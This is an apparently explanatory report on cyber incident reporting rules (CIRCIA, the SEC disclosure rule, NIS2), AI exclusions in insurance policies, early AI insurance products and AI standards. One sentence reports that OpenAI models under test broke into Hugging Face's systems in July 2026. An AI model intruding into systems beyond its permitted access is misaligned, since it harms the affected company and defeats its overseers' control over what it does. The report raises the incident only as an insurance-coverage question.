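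In June 2021, AIG, AXIS, Beazley, Chubb, Hartford, Liberty Mutual and Travelers founded CyberAcuView to pool their data on cyber claims, develop common standards for recording them and work with law enforcement. The seven insurers sold nearly half of US cyber insurance in 2020, going by the market shares that Woods and Wolff list, so the pool has enough claims to be useful. Their participation also shows that large insurers will sometimes share data despite the arithmetic above. They were probably more willing to do so because ransomware had just made each insurer's own records a poor guide to its losses.

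Trout and colleagues treat CyberAcuView as a model for AI insurers. Its effect on cyber insurance is hard for outsiders to judge, because its members' results improved mainly through higher prices. CyberAcuView also can't supply data on firms without insurance, or on attacks that cost less than the deductible and never became claims.

### What CIRCIA requires

Two attacks persuaded Congress that voluntary reporting wasn't enough. In December 2020 the security company FireEye revealed that intruders had broken into its systems through a tampered update from SolarWinds, a software maker whose customers included federal agencies. FireEye had no general legal duty to tell the government. In May 2021 ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast. CISA's acting director told senators that the company had not contacted the agency, which heard about the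 attack from the FBI.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, became law in March 2022. It requires firms to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left CISA to define which firms and incidents the law covers, and the duties start only when CISA's rule takes effect.

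CISA published its proposal in April 2024. According to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), it covers any organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business, and some organisations of any size, such as certain hospitals and defence contractors. The total is about 316,000 organisations, including 72,000 defence contractors that already report to the Department of Defense.

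Under the proposal, a firm would have to report a substantial loss of data or of access to its systems, a serious effect on the safety of its operations, or an attack that stops it from doing business. It would also have to report a break-in through a supplier, such as a cloud company. NotPetya would have qualified on several grounds. The proposal would also cover many ransomware attacks that firms could keep secret under SB 1386 and similar laws because no personal data was stolen.

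The law requires much of the information that insurers have lacked. Where applicable, a report must describe the weakness the attackers used and the defences in place. CISA is supposed to use the reports to assess how well security controls work.

In return, reports are exempt from freedom of information law, and submitting one does not cost a firm its attorney-client privilege. Someone suing the firm cannot use the report as evidence or demand a copy. Regulators generally cannot base an enforcement action on information they have only because of the report.

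This protection covers the report but not the facts of the incident. A customer can still sue over the breach and ask for emails, system logs and perhaps the investigator's findings. The proposal would require firms to keep such records for two years, which would help CISA but could also preserve evidence for a lawsuit. The protection also does not apply to answers that CISA has to obtain by subpoena. A firm that refuses to cooperate may be taken to court and, if it is a federal contractor, could lose government work.

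CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for finishing the rule, then missed its later targets of May and September 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Many firms had also asked for a narrower rule.

The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the text isn't public, so the final version may cover fewer firms than the proposal did. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so no private firm will have to report under CIRCIA before January 2027. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report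 incidents to CISA.

### The SEC rule and NIS2

Two other sets of rules have moved faster. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a disclosure rule for public companies in July 2023. The European Union adopted its second Network and Information Security Directive, NIS2, in December 2022. The three regimes differ most in who gets to read the reports:

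| | CIRCIA | SEC rule | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | CISA | Investors and the public | A national authority or response team |
| Trigger | A substantial incident or a ransom payment | An incident the company judges material | A significant incident |
| Deadline | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Four business days after that judgement | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a final report a month later |
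| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests, with limits on use in court | None | Usually confidential, but the authority may inform the public |

The SEC's four-day deadline starts only when a company concludes that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide this "without unreasonable delay", but one that takes three weeks to work out its losses may still file on time. Under CIRCIA and NIS2, the deadline runs from when the firm realises what has happened, before it can know much about the cost.

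NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and transport. Reporting an incident does not in itself increase a firm's liability. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. So it will take time before anyone can compare reports from across the EU.

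### What the first SEC filings contain

The SEC's rule is the only one of the three that creates a public record. Companies report a material cyber incident under Item 1.05 of a short filing called Form 8-K. Debevoise (2024), a law firm that tracks these filings, counted 11 companies that had done so in roughly the first three months. They disclosed incidents quickly, before analysing the financial effects that the SEC had expected most of them to consider.

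Some companies were disclosing incidents that didn't need an Item 1.05 filing. In January 2024 Microsoft used the item to report that Russian hackers had read some executives' emails, and added that the attack had not materially affected its operations. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that companies had filed out of caution, and that some amended filings concluded there had been no material impact. So in May 2024 SEC staff encouraged companies to report voluntarily under a different heading, Item 8.01, if an incident was not material or they hadn't yet decided whether it was (Debevoise, *Lessons Learned*, 2025).

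The filings then split in two:

| Count up to | Companies using Item 1.05 | Companies using Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 11 | not counted |
| February 2025 | 26 | 28 since the guidance |
| May 2026 | 29 | 50 |

The second row comes from Debevoise's figures as quoted in *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The third comes from compliancehub.wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker* (2026), a second-hand summary of Debevoise's update. If the counts use the same method, only three more companies reported a material incident in 15 months. That seems very low, and a change in Debevoise's method could partly explain it. Companies may also now choose Item 8.01 whenever they are in doubt. The summary reports that most incidents first disclosed under that item were never found to be material.

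Even a generous count gives only 29 companies in 29 months, while US insurers closed nearly 10,000 cyber claims with a payment in 2024 alone. Many of those claims came from firms too small to have public shareholders, and a loss that would ruin a small firm can be immaterial to a large one.

The filings also vary in quality. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but disclosed little more than the bare minimum. Greenberg Traurig found that later filings, particularly those under Item 1.05, gave more detail about the affected systems and data. The SEC does not require companies to publish technical details that would hinder their response. An underwriter can therefore learn that an attack happened, and perhaps later what it cost, but rarely which control would have stopped it.

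Researchers can use the filings for questions that need only a company's name and a date. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) uses Item 1.05 filings from the SEC's database to study how share prices move after a disclosure and whether the reaction depends on company size or industry. Studying security itself would require the kind of detail that CIRCIA calls for.

### Public disclosure or confidential reporting?

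The case for public disclosure is that people who might lose money or data can act on it. Investors can sell their shares, customers can go elsewhere, and other companies can learn that they may be attacked too. Confidential reports don't reach these people, so a hospital group could properly report three serious attacks to CISA without its patients hearing of any of them.

But public disclosure creates liability, so companies have lawyers write the filings with a lawsuit in mind. In October 2024 the SEC fined four companies a total of nearly $7 million for misleading investors with vague or minimising statements about how the SolarWinds attack had affected them. Such fines give companies a reason to be accurate, but also to publish as few statements as possible.

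Timing is another difficulty. In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw the Item 1.05 requirement, according to DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025). They argued that it conflicts with confidential reporting, since a company may have to announce an attack while the authorities are still dealing with it. The SEC allows a delay only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Criminals have also tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023, before it was in force, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack.

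The associations repeated their request in April 2026. In a summary of their letter, ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, warned that published details of a company's security could give attackers a "roadmap". This objection is weak against the incident filings, most of which contain little detail, but stronger against a companion rule that requires companies to describe their security management every year. The associations want the SEC to withdraw that rule too. Freewritings.law reports that they would accept narrower rules and legal protection for forward-looking statements instead.

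Aviation is the usual model for confidential reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, removed their names and published the lessons. People can be candid because NASA has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

CISA's position is more awkward, because it would both ask for candour and enforce the duty to report. Emil Sayegh, the head of a compliance company, told Poireault that CIRCIA would make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority". Enforcement should produce more reports, but they may be more guarded.

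The evidence that publicity improves security is thin. Breach notification laws may have reduced identity theft a little, and share prices fell only slightly after privacy breaches. Confidential reporting has had no comparable test in the United States. Public and confidential reporting can work together, with the victim giving brief public notice of the attack and a detailed private account of how it happened, provided the public notice can wait until the intruders are out.

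### One attack, several reports

Firms object more to the number of reporting duties than to any single one. In 2023 a council set up by CIRCIA to reduce the overlap counted 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes a recent Government Accountability Office panel, which heard that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

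Suppose a listed American bank establishes at 9 a.m. on a Monday that ransomware has stopped its payments. It must tell its banking regulator within 36 hours, by 9 p.m. on Tuesday. If CIRCIA applied, it would have to report to CISA by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If its managers decide on Wednesday that the attack is material, the SEC filing is due the following Tuesday. If the attackers took customer records, the bank must also notify those customers under the laws of the states where they live. The same few people may have to write all these reports and notices while trying to restore payments.

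CIRCIA allows a firm to skip the report to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another agency within a similar timeframe, but only where the two agencies have an agreement. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing duties. Meanwhile, Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026) reports that the government is preparing another 72-hour reporting duty, this one for contractors that hold sensitive federal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that firms file through a single entry point, which would pass each report to the right authorities.

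### What insurers could learn from the reports

In its 2024 proposal, CISA expected about 210,000 reports over eleven years, or roughly 19,000 a year. These reports could also be easier to compare than insurers' claims records. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports. The form records whether an incident involved malware, hacking, deception or an insider, and describes the attackers' methods using terms from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of such methods. CISA has not announced whether firms will use this form under CIRCIA.

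Insurers would not see the individual reports, but the law requires CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter. Their value will depend on how finely CISA breaks them down. A table of attacks by industry, firm size and missing security control would be much more useful to an underwriter than a finding that ransomware rose by 10%.

Even that table would leave out firms that weren't attacked. Suppose 60 of every 100 firms that report an attack had no tested backups. Firms without tested backups suffer 1.5 times as many attacks per firm as the rest if they make up half of all firms, but no more than the rest if they make up 60%. Incident reports can't show which is true, because they come only from victims. Insurers could help because they ask thousands of applicants about their controls every year, including firms that are not later attacked. Someone would have to combine the two sets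 of data to find out which controls work, and CIRCIA doesn't require insurers to contribute theirs.

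## AI exclusions and the first AI insurance policies

When a company's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, the company will usually claim on a policy that does not mention AI. The company and its insurer then have to work out how terms written for other risks apply, as Merck and its insurers did after NotPetya. In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND on 16 September 2026, Sasha Romanosky, who had led the 2019 study of cyber insurance filings, and Celine Robinson examined how common it is for policies not to mention AI. They read state laws, insurers' filings with state regulators, and records of AI incidents and lawsuits. According to Hinton's (2026) summary, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, they found that some insurers exclude AI losses and some expressly cover them, but most do neither.

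RAND used elimination to infer how many insurers are silent about AI. An insurer can also exclude AI from one kind of policy and leave another unchanged. A customer may reasonably expect a policy that doesn't mention AI to pay for an AI loss that would otherwise be covered, but RAND thinks the silence makes a dispute more likely.

RAND also found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market, where insurers submit their policy wording and prices to state regulators. The lack of filings doesn't mean AI insurance has failed, since the earliest known admitted cyber policy came ten years after the first cyber policy went on sale.

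*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent cover, meaning it is in conventional policies that don't mention AI (reported in PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*). The exposure is concentrated in cyber, general liability, directors' liability and technology liability policies (reported in Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The study comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents and so gains if people worry about silent cover. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, also found that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks.

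These insurers may not notice the cost for some time. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in general liability premiums and normally pays $62 million in claims. If AI mistakes add $6 million in claims, its loss ratio rises from 62% to 68%, which it could easily mistake for an ordinary bad year. Its staff will probably record the claims as injuries or property damage, so the insurer will pay for AI losses without learning anything about them.

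In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident raised the question of whether policies that cover computer attacks, but were written with human attackers in mind, also cover an intrusion by an AI system.

### The standard exclusions

Many American insurers base their policies on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. They apply to liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. General liability policies also cover "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.

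| Form | Policy it changes | Injury and property damage from generative AI | Defamation and similar claims from generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Unchanged | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Products liability | Excluded | Unchanged |

Suppose a furniture maker uses a chatbot to write assembly instructions, the chatbot leaves out a step, and a chair collapses under a customer. An ordinary general liability policy would probably cover the injury. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer could refuse to pay because the injury arose out of generative AI. With CG 40 48 attached instead, the policy would still cover the injury, but not a defamatory advertisement written by the same chatbot.

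ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk based the definition on ones from government sources and the NAIC. It is still unclear which systems the definition covers. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. The camera only sorts products into good and bad, so it may not count as generative AI, though an insurer could argue that each verdict is a "response".

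The phrase "arising out of" will probably cause disputes too. An engineer might get a first draft of a design from a chatbot, then spend a month checking and changing it. If the product later injures someone, a court will have to decide whether the chatbot's part was large enough for the exclusion to apply. American courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, which helped Merck. But Merck's insurers relied on an old war clause, while these exclusions refer specifically to AI, so insurers should find them easier to enforce.

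The insurer W.R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an AI exclusion for several specialist kinds of liability insurance. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* calls it the first "absolute" AI exclusion. According to CSIS, it bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Hinton reports that it also extends to staff training, suppliers and public statements about AI. The exclusion would apply if shareholders sued a company's directors for exaggerating what its AI can do, even if no AI system had failed.

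The word "alleged" matters because insurers often have to pay for a customer's legal defence before anyone has established the facts. Under Berkley's wording, a customer could lose that coverage because of an accusation that turns out to be false. But a claimant who hopes to collect from the insurer has a reason to avoid mentioning AI in the lawsuit.

By July 2026 the industry was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Many agents run on generative models, so ISO's forms probably already exclude much of the harm these agents cause. A separate exclusion would matter more in policies that ISO's three forms don't apply to, such as cyber insurance.

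### Filing an exclusion and using it

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. CSIS cites the report and adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Hinton says that over 80% of American property and casualty policies contain some ISO wording. Neither percentage is the share of policies that exclude AI, and RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted ISO's new forms.

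The share of customers affected could be much lower than the share of requests approved. For example, regulators might approve eight of ten requests to exclude AI from insurers of equal size. If only three of those insurers then use the exclusion, each for a fifth of its customers, it affects 6% of the ten insurers' customers. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but has said it has no current plans to do so.

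Insurers also have good reason to file early. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 40,000 policy forms that insurers filed between January and late April. Exclusions made up 38% of the forms, twice the share of coverage extensions, and generative AI was a prominent topic. The analysts thought the most active insurers were preparing for the main renewal seasons. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Carrier Management (2026) that interest is high whenever Verisk introduces a new endorsement, so strong interest in these forms doesn't show that insurers will use them widely.

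Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that she expected rapid adoption but that nobody would know until policies came up for renewal. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that adoption had begun. Thousands of policies would still be a small share in a country with millions of businesses.

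Competition may slow the move to AI exclusions, as it did with silent cyber cover. Lloyd's could order all its underwriters to act together, but insurers can choose whether to use ISO's forms. Brokers are also resisting broad exclusions. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

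Customers who do lose cover may find it hard to replace. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* notes that when ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. A study of building contractors found no admitted AI policy that would restore what the new exclusions remove. Contractors mostly use AI to estimate costs and manage bids, and they may not see this as a risk that needs its own insurance.

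### What the lawsuits and incidents show

Insurers can learn little from the public record of AI lawsuits and incidents. RAND counted 249 lawsuits over generative AI in one database, and 150 of them (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. In another database, it counted 713 public incidents, and 599 of them (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes (fake recordings or images of real people).

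Most insurance customers are companies that use AI in their work, not AI developers or makers of deepfakes. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that these companies barely appear in the data. Only 99 of the lawsuits and 114 of the incidents fall outside the main categories. To set a price, an insurer would need to divide those cases by industry and use, and to know how many companies used AI in the same way without trouble.

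The incident count is also a poor guide to cost. Journalists are likely to notice a fake video of a politician even though it may cause no insurable loss, while a company that finds an expensive error in its own AI system has little reason to publicise it. But some deepfakes cause losses that insurers recognise. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after criminals used one to impersonate its executives.

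Other counts of lawsuits are more alarming. CSIS cites a finding by the AI insurer Testudo that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But a cumulative total can only rise, and few people used generative AI in 2021. CSIS also cites an estimate that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025 alone, three times as many as RAND's entire database contains. The two counts must be based on different definitions, and an insurer's estimate of the risk would depend heavily on which one it used.

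### Guaranteeing a model's performance

One kind of AI insurance avoids much of this data problem. Munich Re launched aiSure at the end of 2018 (Carrier Management, 2025). It lets a company that sells an AI tool guarantee the tool's performance and pass the risk to Munich Re. Companies can also insure tools they have built for themselves. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a Geneva Association report, explains that experts examine the model first and that its error rate affects the price. The policy can pay for a customer's own financial loss without a legal claim.

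Suppose a tool checks 100,000 invoices a year, and its maker guarantees that it will get no more than 2% wrong. Each mistake costs the customer $50. If the tool gets 3% wrong, the extra 1,000 mistakes cost $50,000, and the insurance pays that amount.

Before selling the policy, the insurer can run the tool on 10,000 old invoices with known correct answers. If the tool gets 2% of them wrong, its true error rate is probably within 0.3 percentage points of that. The insurer can produce its own loss data this way, perhaps in an afternoon, while a cyber insurer would need far longer to test a single security control.

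The method works only if future invoices resemble the old ones and the maker doesn't change the tool. A bad update could raise the error rate for every customer at once. The method is also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which can receive almost any question and whose mistakes range from harmless to ruinous. It is better suited to tools with a narrow task, such as a mortgage-screening tool that, according to CSIS, Munich Re evaluated and then insured. Munich Re has since broadened its coverage, which Hinton says now includes losses from bias, privacy violations and harmful content.

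The guarantees resemble the warranties that security vendors began to sell in 2014, which stayed narrow. A vendor that writes its own warranty can use it mainly as marketing. Munich Re has a stronger reason to measure performance carefully, because it pays if the tool fails. But both products cover only failures that someone can define in advance, and a company that fears a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice needs broader coverage.

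In late 2023, the start-up Armilla began offering performance warranties backed by insurers and reinsurers including Swiss Re and Chaucer. It launched a liability policy in 2025.

### Endorsements and standalone policies

Other insurers have added AI to policies they already sold, by means of endorsements, or have written new policies for it. The main products have quite different triggers:

| Product | Launched | Intended customer | What it pays for |
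|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | 2018 | Firms that develop or use AI | Losses when a model performs worse than agreed, and some legal claims |
| Coalition's endorsement | March 2024 | Cyber insurance customers | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes |
| AXA XL's endorsement | Late 2024 | Firms building their own generative AI | Tampering with training data, use of data without permission, breaches of the EU's AI Act |
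| Armilla's liability policy | 2025 | Firms that develop or use AI | Legal costs and damages from a model's errors, and regulatory violations |
| Testudo's policy | January 2026 | Medium-sized and large firms using generative AI | Lawsuits, for example over copyright or injury |

A small company that uses ChatGPT to answer customers' questions would get little from several of these policies. Jia and colleagues note that AXA XL's endorsement may not apply to firms that only use another company's model. Coalition's 2024 endorsement would help if a criminal imitated the owner's voice to order a payment, but not if the chatbot gave a customer bad advice. Testudo is looking for larger firms to insure.

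Businesses have a growing choice of AI cover. AIUC offers standalone policies alongside its certification of AI agents, and the London insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that Coalition announced endorsements on 2 December to confirm and expand its AI cover. In China, the insurer PICC is testing a policy for firms whose AI services harm someone's reputation or infringe their copyright. It pays only if the injured person makes a formal claim to a court, an arbitrator or another authority during the policy period.

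Testudo's policy is "claims-made", which means it generally covers claims made while it is in force rather than harm done in that time. This lets the insurer close its books sooner and change its prices as the law develops. The customer has to keep renewing to stay covered, because a lawsuit over something its chatbot wrote in 2026 may not arrive until 2028. By then, the insurer may have raised the price or left the market.

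CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25–50 million per customer. That would be plenty for most small businesses, but a bank or hospital group could need far more. Insurers can also limit their losses without excluding AI outright, by capping AI claims at a small part of a policy's total limit. For example, a firm with a $10 million cyber policy might not realize that it covers only $500,000 of AI losses.

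Several of these insurers inspect their customers. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that Armilla requires continuing assessments of model quality, and Beazley's underwriters ask set questions about how a customer manages its AI. In performance insurance, the inspector tests what the policy covers, so the results should be more useful than those of a general security audit. These tests could make AI tools safer if insurers require customers to fix the problems found, but there is no claims record yet to show whether they have. Some early cyber insurers also began with thorough inspections, then cut them back when competitors asked fewer questions.

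### Insurance for AI developers

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. CSIS, which cites the report, describes this as small compared with the lawsuits that OpenAI and its rivals face. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over pirated books, according to S&P Global. The full $300 million would pay a fifth of a settlement that size, if OpenAI's policies covered copyright claims.

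A $300 million limit is not unusually low for a new kind of risk. Many large companies could not get that much cyber cover after the Target breach. But a data breach is easier to price than the claims AI developers face, which range from copyright infringement to wrongful death. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said insurers lack the capacity to cover the developers fully.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies that a firm owns to insure itself. A captive can help its owner set money aside and can buy reinsurance, but the owner still bears any loss that the captive doesn't pass on to reinsurers.

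AI developers pass much of the risk to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that pays $60,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million because of a fault in it can recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. Customers have some protection from intellectual property claims, which dominate the lawsuits, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have promised to compensate them for those claims. For injuries, discrimination and most other harm, customers depend on their own insurance, to which insurers are adding exclusions.

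### Generative AI on Berliner's criteria

The Geneva Association report scored generative AI on Berliner's nine criteria:

| Criterion | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services at many firms |
| Average loss per event | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very costly |
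| Loss exposure | There is little data on how often losses occur, though losses should become frequent enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to verify how customers manage AI |
| Insurance premium | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond what small firms can afford |
| Cover limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover for harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
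| Legal restrictions | The law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing |

In their research summary, Jia and colleagues name maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the three that stand out. CSIS names the same three in its main discussion of the scoring, but replaces average loss with loss frequency in its list of key judgements. The scores come from the Geneva Association, so its version is the one to use. The Association warns that the scoring is subjective and meant as a starting point for discussion.

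The result for average loss is the least convincing. To illustrate it, CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's error cost Air Canada with Arup's $25 million loss, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's settlement. These are four different kinds of event, which an insurer would price separately, and the Google figure is what the claimant asked for. Costs may vary much less within one kind of loss, such as deepfake payment fraud, and the insurer can cap what it pays.

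Caps do less to solve the problem of maximum loss. Biener and colleagues were too optimistic about this problem for cyber risk, but the Geneva Association's pessimism about it for AI seems better founded. Many products rely on the same few foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude), so a single fault could spread through all of them.

RAND describes another way for losses to accumulate, which it calls legal shock. Suppose 5,000 employers use AI to screen job applicants in the same way, and a court rules that this practice is unlawful. All of them could face claims over past screening, even though every model worked as intended. An insurer could limit its exposure to a faulty model by choosing customers that use different developers, but that would not help here because the customers all follow the same practice.

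Jia and colleagues found that older kinds of AI are much easier to insure. These systems, which make predictions or sort items into categories, do narrow tasks and fail more predictably, which fits Munich Re's decision to start with performance guarantees in 2018. Berkley's exclusion treats all AI as one risk, so it removes cover for these systems too.

Abraham and Sharkey predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that policies that are silent on AI already cover AI liability, and that affirmative cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance became a large business despite doing poorly on several of Berliner's criteria. But their argument is weaker for the next few years, because insurers can remove silent cover faster than they can build a market to replace it.

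### Do businesses want to buy it?

The Geneva Association also surveyed 600 people in six countries who help decide what insurance their companies buy. More than 90% saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness surprisingly high and advise caution. In the same report, a manager at the insurer Tokio Marine writes that demand is still limited. People also tend to overstate in surveys what their companies would spend, as AIG found when the traders who had promised to buy its insurance bought none.

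Demand was stronger among firms that used generative AI often or had already suffered a severe failure. This may be adverse selection, or firms may just be learning about the risk from experience.

Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance broker CRC Specialty, thinks it may take real losses to sell AI insurance (Snape, 2026). Businesses recognise the risk, but have to weigh it against the rest of their insurance budget. The survey suggests that another obstacle is firms' belief that they are already insured, since more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms thought their existing policies covered generative AI. Many of them may be right for now, because so many policies are silent on AI. These firms have little reason to pay for a separate policy until an insurer adds an exclusion or refuses a claim.

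## AI standards, audits and incident reporting

An insurer that wants to cover AI has to tell careful customers from careless ones, but most insurers have little information for doing so. CSIS quotes a Lloyd's Market Association survey in which insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data about it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the underwriters seem to have little evidence for their confidence. Frameworks, audits and incident reports could give them better evidence, and AI now has early versions of all three.

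### Frameworks copied from cybersecurity

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Like the agency's cybersecurity framework, it is voluntary, has no pass mark, and describes outcomes rather than methods. Its four functions are "govern" (who is responsible for AI risks), "map" (what a system is for and whom it could harm), "measure" (how the firm tests it) and "manage" (what the firm does about the problems it finds). These divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and a firm can again compare a current profile with a target one. In doing so, a hospital that uses AI to read scans might discover that nobody has checked the system's accuracy on patients from a newly acquired clinic.

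The main difference is that the cybersecurity framework mostly helps a firm protect its own systems and data, while the AI framework also deals with harm to other people, such as job applicants whom a program rejects unfairly. NIST added a profile for generative AI to the AI framework in July 2024.

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is an even closer copy of the security standard ISO 27001. Under both, a firm sets a policy, assesses its risks, chooses controls from a list and reviews the results, and an outside assessor can certify that it does so. ISO 42001 also requires the firm to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. Its certificate has the same limitation as the ISO 27001 certificate, since it shows that a firm manages AI in an organised way, not that its chatbot gives correct answers.

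Trout and colleagues compare these two with a pair of newer standards, using the example of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact:

| Standard | Issued by | First release | Revised | Certificate | Approach to hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework | US government | 2023 | Every few years | No | Recommends ways to measure and reduce them |
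| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | 2023 | Probably every five years | Yes | Doesn't mention them, but requires firms to define their own tests |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | 2025 | Unknown | Yes | Has a general control for invalid outputs |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | 2025 | Quarterly | Yes | Prescribes safeguards and requires a pass in outside tests |

Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, disclose that they work for AIUC. The comparison is still useful because the differences it describes are mostly factual, but it favours AIUC-1 by concentrating on the features AIUC chose to build. A general standard that changes slowly also has advantages. A firm can apply ISO 42001 to a ten-year-old recommendation system as well as to an agent, and it doesn't have to change its procedures every three months.

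The older frameworks may also matter more in court. According to Trout and colleagues, American courts rarely refer to ISO 27001 when deciding whether a firm's security was reasonable, and prefer NIST's framework, probably because it is free and comes from a government body. Trout and colleagues expect the same for AI.

The case for frequent revision is that AI agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could handle tasks eight times as long at each annual audit as at the one before.

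### AIUC-1 and the policy that goes with it

AIUC-1 applies to companies that sell or use AI agents, and covers security, safety and reliability. To address hallucinations, for example, it calls for filters that check answers against source material and citations that users can follow. An outside evaluator tests the agent every quarter, and the company keeps its certificate only if the agent reaches set scores. Trout and colleagues compare this testing to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether the car has brakes.

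AIUC also sells insurance and requires customers to hold the certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

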